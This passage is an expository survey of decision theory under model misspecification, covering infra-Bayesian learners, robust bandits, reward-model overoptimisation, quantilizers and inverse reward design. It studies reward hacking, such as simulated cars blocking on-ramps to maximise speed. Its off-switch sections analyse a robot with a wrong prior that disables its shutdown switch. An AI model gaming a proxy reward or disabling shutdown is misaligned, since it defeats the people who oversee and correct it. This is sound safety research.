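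Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, uses a credal set in which the answers are fair coin flips and Omega may choose between the questions in any way. In one distribution in the set, Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever it can. Under that distribution, betting on yes both times has an expected payoff of −$0.475. Every other plan to bet also loses under some distribution. Declining pays zero under every distribution in the set, so she declines, without needing a theory of how Omega chooses.

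The example depends on Omega foreseeing her exact choice. If Ingrid could settle each bet with a coin flip hidden from Omega, she would be right half the time whatever Omega asked, and she would bet under the maximin rule. Diffractor and Vanessa exclude such coins because an agent's random numbers may be biased or readable from outside.

### Updating without changing one's mind

An agent that uses sets of distributions runs into problems when it learns something. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which an agent sees a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two reward rules applies. The first rule pays 1 for saying what the coin shows and 0 otherwise. Under the second, the agent gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

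| Plan | Expected reward, first rule | Expected reward, second rule | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the flip, the agent prefers the plan of always saying "tails". Suppose the coin then lands heads and the agent considers only what can still happen. Each answer scores 1 under one rule and 0 under the other, so both have a worst case of 0, and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

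The agent can fix this by remembering the reward it would have received under each rule if the coin had landed tails. Weighted by the probability of one half, that reward is 0.5 under the first rule and 0.25 under the second. The worst case is now 0.25 for saying "heads" and 0.5 for saying "tails", as in the original plan. Unlike plain credal sets, infra-Bayesian beliefs therefore attach to each distribution a number that records the value from branches the agent has already ruled out.

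### The robust bandit

Most of the theorems so far concern the robust bandit, a game over T rounds between a learner and an adversary. Both know the hypothesis class H, and each hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to every arm x.

1. The adversary fixes a true hypothesis h* in H and doesn't reveal it.
2. In each round t, the learner picks an arm xₜ.
3. The adversary picks a distribution Pₜ from the credal set h*(xₜ).
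4. The learner sees an outcome yₜ drawn from Pₜ and receives the reward r(xₜ, yₜ).

The adversary may change its choice each round based on everything that has happened so far. The game assumes that the learner knows the function r, which represents what people want, so the learner only has to learn how the world behaves.

Let V* be the highest expected reward that any arm guarantees under the true hypothesis:

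V* = max over x of min over P in h*(x) of E[r(x, y)].

The regret is then

R_T = T·V* − E[r(x₁, y₁) + … + r(x_T, y_T)].

Regret here compares the learner with a player who knows h* but doesn't know what the adversary will pick. Kosoy acknowledges that this is weaker than the usual comparison with the best fixed arm, and describes it as the tradeoff for weaker assumptions.

Her thesis illustrates the benefit of those assumptions with the example of a town setting its traffic lights. One road runs from a residential area to the beach, another runs from there to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Residents make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but their choice between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and possibly the lights. A hypothesis specifies the average number of leisure trips and of trips on the crossing road, but leaves open how the leisure trips divide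 between beach and cinema.

Say there are 600 leisure trips and 400 crossing trips a day, and each light repeats its cycle every 60 seconds. Drivers who arrive at random at a light that is red for s seconds of each minute wait s²/120 seconds on average. The table gives the total waiting time in seconds for two settings.

| Red time for beach and cinema drivers | Everyone goes to the beach | Everyone goes to the cinema |
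|---|---|---|
| 20 and 40 seconds | 8,667 | 14,667 |
| 30 and 30 seconds | 10,500 | 10,500 |

Of these two settings, the maximin rule picks the equal one. The town has to learn only two totals and doesn't need a model of why people prefer the beach. Ordinary bandit methods don't fit this problem, because the traffic has no fixed distribution. Adversarial bandit methods don't fit either, because they require the reward to change in a regular way with the setting, and drivers may change their habits abruptly when a red light exceeds some length.

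### From a regret bound to a practical running time

Kosoy proved that for a large class of these problems, including the traffic lights, a learner can keep its regret to about √T, up to logarithmic factors. Her algorithm is optimistic, meaning that it acts on the most favourable hypothesis still consistent with the data. It therefore either earns the reward that hypothesis guarantees or finds evidence against it. She did not prove a bound on the algorithm's running time.

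Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider range of decisions, including reinforcement learning in episodes with a finite number of states. For that problem, the best previous bound grew with T^(2/3), where T is the number of episodes, and theirs grows with √T. Over a million episodes, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000, before constant factors. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient either, and they left open whether an efficient one can match the bound.

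In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak presented a fast learner for a narrow case. The arms and the outcomes are points in two balls, and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome, like the equation that fixes the total number of leisure trips. The solutions to these equations must not come close to merely touching the edge of the outcome ball, because a small error in an equation could then greatly change which outcomes it allows.

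Their learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that covers the combinations of arm and average outcome it has found the adversary able to produce. It plays the arm with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid. This worst-case estimate is optimistic because the adversary may have options it hasn't used yet. If the adversary uses one, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid. Each enlargement multiplies the volume by at least a constant factor, so only a logarithmic number can occur. Directions that the adversary never uses remain unknown, but this does no harm.

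In the first version, the learner plays one arm for a block of n rounds before deciding whether to enlarge the ellipsoid. The few blocks that lead to an enlargement can each add about n to the regret, and the T/n others add about √n each. The total, n + T/√n, is smallest when n is about T^(2/3), which makes the regret about T^(2/3) as well. The improved version checks after every round and ends the block once the evidence is strong enough, which reduces the regret to about √T. Kosoy and Pathak report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found this improvement when they gave it their accumulated notes. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because the game includes an ordinary bandit problem with a known lower bound of that order.

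Small generalisations make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless one also exists for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Two examples are replacing the outcome ball with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes, and letting the arms fill a general shape with flat faces. In these cases the planning problem, finding the best arm when the true hypothesis is known, is hard even before any learning is required. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which planning is easy but learning is still hard, so a device that solved the planning problem would not be enough. The efficient case is an advance on a regret bound alone, but it is still far from the kind of problem a robot or a chatbot faces.

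### A first working agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, present what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. Their workshop paper covers stateless problems, in which an action never changes the situation the agent faces next. The agent stores a finite list of distributions, each with a record of value from branches already ruled out, and picks the policy with the best worst case. When the list held only one distribution, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four ordinary two-armed bandits.

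In the first test of Knightian uncertainty, one arm pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and the probabilities may change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes the second arm, which guarantees a payout probability of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian comparison agent was certain that both probabilities sat at particular ends of their ranges, and some of these agents chose the first arm. As Aryal and colleagues note, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm, so this test shows only that a badly chosen prior can hurt performance.

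Another test was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave behind an open box containing 1. The agent followed the optimal policy of taking only the closed box when the predictor was more than 55 per cent accurate. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

The most informative experiment is a two-armed bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent must learn which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also occasionally gives a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky, while the Bayesian agents assign that a prior probability. One Bayesian agent is greedy, always taking the action that looks best, and the other uses Thompson sampling. Regret here is measured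 against a player who knows the true world.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
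| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior, but it did poorly when most worlds were safe. The figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which each choice of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a median regret of 39.6 would mean that the agent chose that arm in 99 of them. It identified the better arm and then avoided it, because in a risky world that arm would be the trap.

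Even the badly wrong prior gave the risky world a probability of 1 per cent, so the Bayesian agents had a grain of truth and their model family was well-specified. They failed because they started with bad odds and had too little time to correct them. The experiment supports maximin choice as protection against a bad prior, but it doesn't test what happens when the model family leaves out the true world.

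### What must still be true

Infra-Bayesianism still assumes that the class contains a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis no longer has to describe the world completely. In the robust bandit, for example, h* belongs to H by definition. A designer can even include the hypothesis that anything may happen, which is true in every world, but it guarantees only the best worst-case outcome, which may be very little.

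The strength of the approach's guarantee therefore depends on how informative the true hypotheses in the class are. Several can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy point out that a low-regret learner's average reward will approach or exceed the highest value that any of them guarantees. A partial hypothesis can also be false, in which case its regret bound no longer applies. For example, the assumption of a steady number of leisure trips fails if the town's residents go out less in winter.

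Matolcsi's essay examines how far partial hypotheses, which it calls laws, reach beyond the cases they describe. Suppose the agent with two levers now incurs a loss of 1 each time it pulls the wrong lever and a loss of 1 in each round when the light is on. The light is on in rounds whose number has no square factor above 1 (rounds 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and so on). No model with finitely many states predicts this sequence, but it follows a simple law that the light is off in every fourth and every ninth round.

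An agent with low regret under that law cannot have a policy that pulls the wrong lever whenever this sequence appears. Under the law, an adversary could keep the light on in about 67 per cent of rounds, while in the actual sequence it is on in about 61 per cent. Against an agent with such a policy, the adversary would give up having the light on in those extra 6 per cent of rounds to make the agent lose 1 in every round, and the agent would have high regret. This guarantee does not extend to a Bayesian with finite-state hypotheses.

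The essay nonetheless concludes that the provable guarantees are "pretty weak", because this protection can lapse when things go well. Suppose an agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand and expects the worst from everything else. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin, and together these are worth more to it than an unburnt hand. An adversary would not allow that much good luck just to get the agent to touch the stove, so none of the agent's laws accounts for what it has seen. Low regret under those laws therefore no longer implies that the agent will avoid the stove. Keeping the guarantee requires the class to include laws that explain both the stove and most of the agent's good luck.

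One possible repair is a law that limits the average harm from everything apart from the stove, but it is hard to choose the period for the average. Any fixed period fails in a world where the good and bad spells keep getting longer, like the runs of the doubling coin. If the period is the agent's whole lifetime, the agent may be unable to test the law in time. For example, to test a law under which the stove burns for the first half of the agent's life and then turns things to gold, the agent would have to spend half its life touching stoves.

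A defender of the approach replied in the comments that a natural algorithm follows hypotheses that still look plausible, so it would touch the stove only if one of them implied that it should. The defender conceded that the regret bound alone doesn't ensure this and proposed a stricter requirement, but withdrew it because two hypotheses can both be true and share no optimal policy. The discussion ended with the tentative suggestion that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove now and then, in case that helps in some way it hasn't ruled out. This is a fair defence of exploration, but it gives up the promise that an agent will act on a regularity once it has learned it.

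They also disagreed about whether a class rich enough to cover the real world can be practical to learn with. The defender thinks it can, partly because deep learning shows that simple algorithms can work across many domains. Matolcsi doubts that theory can do much to identify which classes are realistic. Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results partly support this doubt, but they concern the worst case, and typical problems may be easier.

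### Excessive caution

Maximin choice can forgo a lot of reward in a world that isn't hostile. In the test with two ranges of probabilities, the infra-Bayesian agent would stay with the second arm even if the first had given higher rewards a thousand times in a row. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct because an adversary might be making the first arm look attractive, but in an indifferent world the agent just loses reward. Maximin can also fail to favor any action, because if the credal set includes a disaster that no action can avert, every action may have the same worst case.

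Some of this caution comes from having too few hypotheses. The agent in that test had only one, the full pair of ranges, so it had nothing to learn. If the class had also included the narrower hypothesis that the first arm always pays out with probability at least 0.6, and that hypothesis were true, a low-regret learner would have to earn about 0.6 per round in the long run. Designers can reduce the caution by adding narrower hypotheses, but the agent then has more to learn. The economist Giacomo Lanzani has studied a different adjustment, in which an agent's caution depends on how well its models have fit the data so far.

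However, an agent has to try risky actions to learn to be less cautious. In the bandit with a trap, it could discover that the world is safe only by repeatedly pulling the arm that might lose it 1,000.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

In learning theory, a trap is an action whose bad consequences are permanent. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. Behind one it will receive the best possible reward forever, and behind the other the worst. Under one hypothesis, the good door is on the left, and under another it is on the right. Whichever door the agent tends to choose, it has high regret under one of the hypotheses, and it learns which is true only after it can no longer change the outcome.

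Infra-Bayesian learners face the same difficulty, since an ordinary hypothesis is a credal set with one member. If the designer puts both possibilities into a single credal set, the maximin rule ranks the doors equally. Combining them helps only when there is a safe alternative, such as staying outside for a modest reward, and then the agent never goes in.

Both classical and infra-Bayesian theorems usually exclude traps by assumption, often by requiring that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Bandits satisfy this condition trivially because they have no states, and episodic reinforcement learning starts afresh after each episode. Matolcsi's essay treats traps as a separate problem that infra-Bayesianism doesn't try to solve, but also as a serious limit on any theory of real agents, because the world is full of traps, death being the most obvious. Appel and Kosoy list a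 self-driving car among the possible applications of their framework, but a fatal crash can't be undone by starting a new episode. An agent that can't safely discover traps for itself needs to learn about them from its designers or from someone who demonstrates safe behaviour, as Bengio and colleagues suggested for their guardrail.

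## Acting on a reward model that may be wrong

The guarantees for infra-Bayesian learners assume that the learner knows its reward function and is uncertain only about the world. In practice the reward is often just as doubtful, because a designer wrote it by hand and left things out, or a network inferred it from human choices using a questionable behavioural model. Such a reward is a proxy that only roughly tracks what people want. Some methods accept this and try to limit the harm from optimising it.

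### How the true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured that harm in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models while tracking the gold score.

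They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the system keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the optimised system from the original one. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gain in gold reward follows

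best-of-n: d(α − βd)  reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. In both cases the gold reward first rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold reward would peak when the system picked the best of about 150 responses. With 24 million responses to choose from, it would do no better than the original model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

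Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will then score, on average, 1 point above average on the gold reward. A higher proxy score still means a higher gold reward on average, so the errors of real reward models must behave differently from such noise.

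Gao and colleagues got better results with larger reward models and more data, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Developers commonly add a penalty on the KL divergence to reinforcement learning. In this study, the penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Dropping the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward.

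Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the system knows nothing about the others. The best it can do is pick the best relevant response among those 2M, so its expected gain is at most

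σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence it may use. If pM is 1,000, the data can support a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations. Raising pM to a million lifts this only to 5.4, and the divergence worth using rises from about 7.6 to 14.5. Beyond that point, more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. But their theory covers only errors caused by too little data. They assume that the labels are either correct or noisy in exactly the way the Bradley–Terry model describes. As with doubly robust estimates, more data won't remove a mistake that raters share.

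### Picking at random from the top few per cent

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the search itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her design, the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. The quantilizer ranks these actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1, it samples from the whole base distribution. As q shrinks, it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action.

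The quantilizer keeps only a fraction q of the base distribution, so each remaining action becomes at most 1/q times as likely as before. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the harm from sampling the base distribution, whatever harms the proxy omits. Suppose people would come up with a disastrous plan once in a million attempts. If the proxy ranked every disastrous plan at the top, a maximiser would pick one every time. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer would pick one at most once in 10,000 attempts, whatever the proxy's ranking.

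The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If people would produce a disastrous plan once in a hundred attempts, the bound for q = 0.01 is 100 per cent, and a bad enough proxy could fill the top 1 per cent with disasters. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider this the main problem with the design. The base distribution must be safe to sample from, yet a random action from its top 1 per cent must be likely to solve the task. For a task that people would solve once in a billion attempts, q would have to be about a billionth, and the bound on harm would be a billion times the base level.

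Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, suppose a plan has three harmful steps, each with a base probability of 1 in 100. A person would take all three about once in a million attempts, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses each step separately may take all three with certainty. Choosing whole plans at once avoids this but requires a base distribution over whole plans.

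Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, since it returns any given response at most n times as often as the original model would. This limit holds even on the part of Gao's curve where the gold reward is falling, so it prevents a large increase in rare disasters but not an ordinary decline in quality.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. He writes the true reward as *U* + *I*, where *U* is the proxy and *I* is whatever it leaves out. If *I* is never positive and averages at least −*k* under the base distribution, the quantilizer's true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus *k*/*q*. No other strategy has a better worst case. If *I* has no upper bound, the guarantee fails, because the base distribution's good average may come from a few excellent actions that the proxy ranks low and the quantilizer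 discards. If *I* is unbounded in both directions, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In a pinball game, an agent that maximised the score trapped the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilizers beat the maximiser on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation on only one, a hopping robot with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. The quantilizers learned from only a sample of human play, and their networks only approximated the distribution the theory calls for.

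### Staying where the proxy works

A quantilizer's guarantee doesn't use any information about how good the proxy is. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the fact that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want under ordinary behaviour. In the paper's traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and the designer wants short commutes. Under normal driving, a higher average speed means shorter commutes, so average speed looks like a sensible reward. But cars trained to maximise it learn to block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic moving fast while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

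Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward under some base policy, such as normal driving. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy does. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

with both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved. To calculate it, divide the new probability of each situation and action by its old probability, average this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, and subtract 1.

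Suppose the correlation is 0.8. A policy that raises the proxy by 0.9 with a χ² of 1 is sure to raise the true reward by at least 0.375. If another policy raises the proxy by 1.0 but moves further away, to a χ² of 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The same formula applies to a quantilizer that makes a single choice. If proxy scores are normally distributed, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is sure to improve on its base distribution only if the correlation is above 0.81. For q = 0.01, the correlation must be above 0.96.

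Standard chatbot training penalises the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities of each response. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend two changes. The first is to replace KL with χ², which penalises very unusual behaviour much more heavily. If an action becomes 1,000 times as likely, its weight is roughly log 1,000, or about 7, under KL and about 1,000 under χ². The second is to compare the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than usual each time left patients with blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

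The table gives the median true reward in four of their tasks (higher is better). For the chatbot, a larger reward model stands in for the true reward. Each chatbot response is a single action, so the last column differs from the previous one only in using χ².

| Task | Base policy | Proxy without a penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
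| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, the optimised policy did far worse than the base policy on every task. The χ² penalty did best of these options on every task, but for the chatbot its lead was smaller than the variation between runs. Staying close to the base policy can also greatly limit performance. On the pandemic task, a policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65, far above any of the policies trained with a penalty.

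These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, and finding it required the true reward. The theory gives a formula for the strength, but it depends on the correlation r, which a designer without the true reward can only estimate. The theorem lets a designer avoid policies that might do worse than the base policy, but it doesn't guarantee that any policy will do better.

### A written reward as evidence

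Designers usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, and only for those situations. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt, so she doesn't think to mention lava. If the robot later meets lava and follows her reward literally, it may drive into it.

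Their method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the training environment. For a true reward with weights w, the probability that the designer writes the reward w̃ is proportional to

exp(β · the average true reward, under w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training),

where β sets how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over w. Since the training maps contain no lava, any weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there. The robot therefore learns a good deal about grass and nothing about lava.

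The robot still has to decide how to act on that uncertainty. Suppose it draws three rewards from its posterior, which agree about grass and dirt but give lava values of −5, 0 and +5. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximises the average would take a short cut through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of the sampled rewards, so it goes around the lava. In simple simulated worlds, this reliably kept the robot out of the lava. The method still helped in a harder version, where the robot had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. It did worse when Alice defined her reward on a classifier's labels (grass, dirt or target) instead of on the readings. The labels are not a linear function of the readings, which made it harder to find a linear reward that matched the behaviour in training.

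Worst-case planning also needs a point of comparison. If a reward's zero point is arbitrary, shifting it can change the planner's decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting the zero at the robot's typical experience in training, but they expect the right choice to vary from one problem to another.

A robot that plans this way avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things like a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest having it ask the designer follow-up questions. The method can also be misspecified itself, because it needs a prior that covers at least a reasonable approximation of the true reward and a correct account of how designers make mistakes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the method requires knowing which rewards the designer could have written and how an agent would plan with each.

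### Several reward models at once

Developers of language models can apply the same pessimism without modelling the designer. They can train several reward models on the same comparisons, starting from different random settings, and use the lowest score or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. Suppose three models give one response scores of 8, 8 and 8, and another 12, 3 and 12. The second response has the higher average, 9, but developers using the lowest score would prefer the first, because its lowest score is 8 rather than 3. Disagreement suggests that a response is unlike anything in the training data, so a high score is weak evidence that the response is good.

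Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, in a set-up like Gao's. In reinforcement learning, it worked best with a small KL penalty. The same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the models often share errors. For example, if every model overrates long answers, the lowest score overrates them too. Ensembles whose models differed from the start of pretraining did better than those whose models differed only in the final stage of training, which fits this explanation.

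Pessimism also has theoretical support. Banghua Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023 that a policy trained on the maximum-likelihood reward can fail where a pessimistic version succeeds, provided the data cover a good policy's behaviour well enough. Their proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that the reward is linear in known features.

In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues still described ensembles and pessimistic adjustments as ways to mitigate overoptimisation. They say earlier researchers often took the reward model as given and didn't ask how much optimisation its data could support. They give a limit on divergence that grows with the logarithm of the amount of data and applies however the system uses its comparisons. An ensemble can therefore help a system get closer to what its data allow, but not exceed it.

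### When there is nothing left to learn

Rohin Shah doubts that uncertainty about the reward solves the underlying problem. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning* he considers a system that has updated on all the information it could ever get. It would maximise the average of the reward functions it still considered possible. That average is a single reward function, so the system would again face all the dangers of maximising a wrong one. The appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* makes the same mathematical point, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose worst-case planning.

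Pessimism is exempt from this argument only while the learner is still uncertain. A learner with a misspecified model can become nearly certain of a wrong reward, as the economist did about cold drinks. The worst case among its remaining hypotheses is then hardly different from the average, so it has no reason left to be cautious. Shah adds that most researchers don't propose uncertainty as a solution to this problem and that it can help in other ways. For example, it gives a system a reason to accept correction while it still has something to learn.

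### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this reason in a game between a robot and a human. The robot's only goal is to benefit the human. It is considering an action worth U to the human, but doesn't know U. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

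Suppose the robot thinks U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, its expected value is 2. If it waits and the human always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when U is positive, so its expected value is 6. Waiting is better because the human's decision carries information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

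People make mistakes, though. If the human decides wrongly 10 per cent of the time, waiting is still better in this example, with an expected value of 5. But once the robot is more than 90 per cent sure that the action is good, it does better to bypass the human, because its own chance of being wrong is then lower than the human's. This is sometimes the right result. A self-driving car, for example, should not let a toddler switch it off. A robot that is completely certain of U will wait only if the human never errs.

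Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants would keep it deferential but make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty was exactly what the evidence justified, and extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. The model assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. The researchers left the effects of a misspecified model to future work.

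### When the robot's prior is wrong

Ryan Carey took up that question in 2017, describing scenarios in which a programmer's error in the set of possible reward functions removes the system's incentive to obey a shutdown command. The off-switch game shows how this can happen. Suppose the action's true value to the human, U, is -10, but the programmer forgot the kind of harm it does, so every reward function in the robot's prior makes U positive. The robot will then treat any attempt to switch it off as a mistake. By its estimate, waiting can only lose value, so it disables the switch, which was meant to prevent harmful actions like this one.

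More observation doesn't help, because the prior gave the true reward probability zero. Carey concluded that obedience to a shutdown command should rest on weaker assumptions than the whole prior being correct, for example that one small, verified module works.

In 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared robots that always obey with robots that act on what they infer the human wants. If people sometimes give bad orders and the robot has the right model, inferring their preferences works better than following every order literally. If the model leaves out features that people care about, this advantage can disappear, and simple obedience may be the better policy. Milli and colleagues suggest that robots should decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

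They also proposed a way to detect missing features from the robot's response to its first orders. A robot that fits its reward estimate to a single order should normally find a reward that makes the order the best choice, and so obey. Suppose a robot compares routes by time and cost, and its owner orders a slower, more expensive one because it runs along the coast. No sensible weighting of time and cost makes that route best. The owner may have made a mistake, but if such orders keep coming, the robot is probably missing a feature and should default to obeying. The check fails when the missing feature agrees with the others. If the coastal route were also the cheapest, the robot would obey but wrongly infer that the owner chose the route for its low cost.

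### How many parts have to work

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner criticises designs based on reward uncertainty for needing too many components to be right at once. The system needs a suitable set of possible rewards, including features that its designers may not have thought of, as well as models of people's mistakes and beliefs. It must also learn its own world model and identify in it the person whose preferences it is supposed to serve. If it identifies something slightly different, it may infer the "preferences" of something that isn't a person. Turner grants that further research may solve any one of these problems, but he is concerned that the whole approach is so sensitive to them.

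He prefers designs that depend on fewer assumptions. In his example, an agent predicts how highly a person would rate each action after careful thought, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Turner thinks that errors in these predictions would almost certainly not turn the agent against people's interests. This design avoids having to separate preferences from mistakes, but its predictor is also a learned proxy. An agent that searches many actions for the highest predicted rating will tend to find ones that the predictor overrates, as happens in best-of-n sampling, so this design would also need a limit on the search.

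## How much damage a small modelling error does

Turner worries that reward uncertainty requires too many components to be right at once. How serious this is depends on how much a small error in a component changes the result. An engineer can work with a slightly wrong figure for the weight of steel because the error in the answer is about as small as the error in the figure. If reward inference works the same way, every advance in psychology will improve the inferred rewards, and an approximately right model family is enough. If a tiny error can reverse the conclusion, a model of people might have to be perfect before anyone could rely on it. Skalse and Abate write that misspecification may be manageable in the first case and practically insurmountable in the second.

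### What it means to be robust

Skalse and Abate (2023) formalised this question in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A person has a true reward function R* and acts according to a behavioural model g, so the learner observes the policy g(R*). The learner assumes a different model f and infers a reward function R that fits, meaning f(R) = g(R*). It has unlimited data and observes the policy exactly, so any error comes from the wrong model or from ambiguity in the reward.

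The model f is robust to misspecification with g if

f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are close enough, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂.

The definition adds three conditions to exclude odd cases. The model f must meet the same standard when it is correct, it must be able to explain every policy that g can produce, and f and g must differ.

The 2023 paper uses two standards for whether two reward functions are "close enough". The weaker standard requires them to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The stricter standard matters because real systems seldom find the optimal policy, so they need a reward function that correctly compares imperfect policies.

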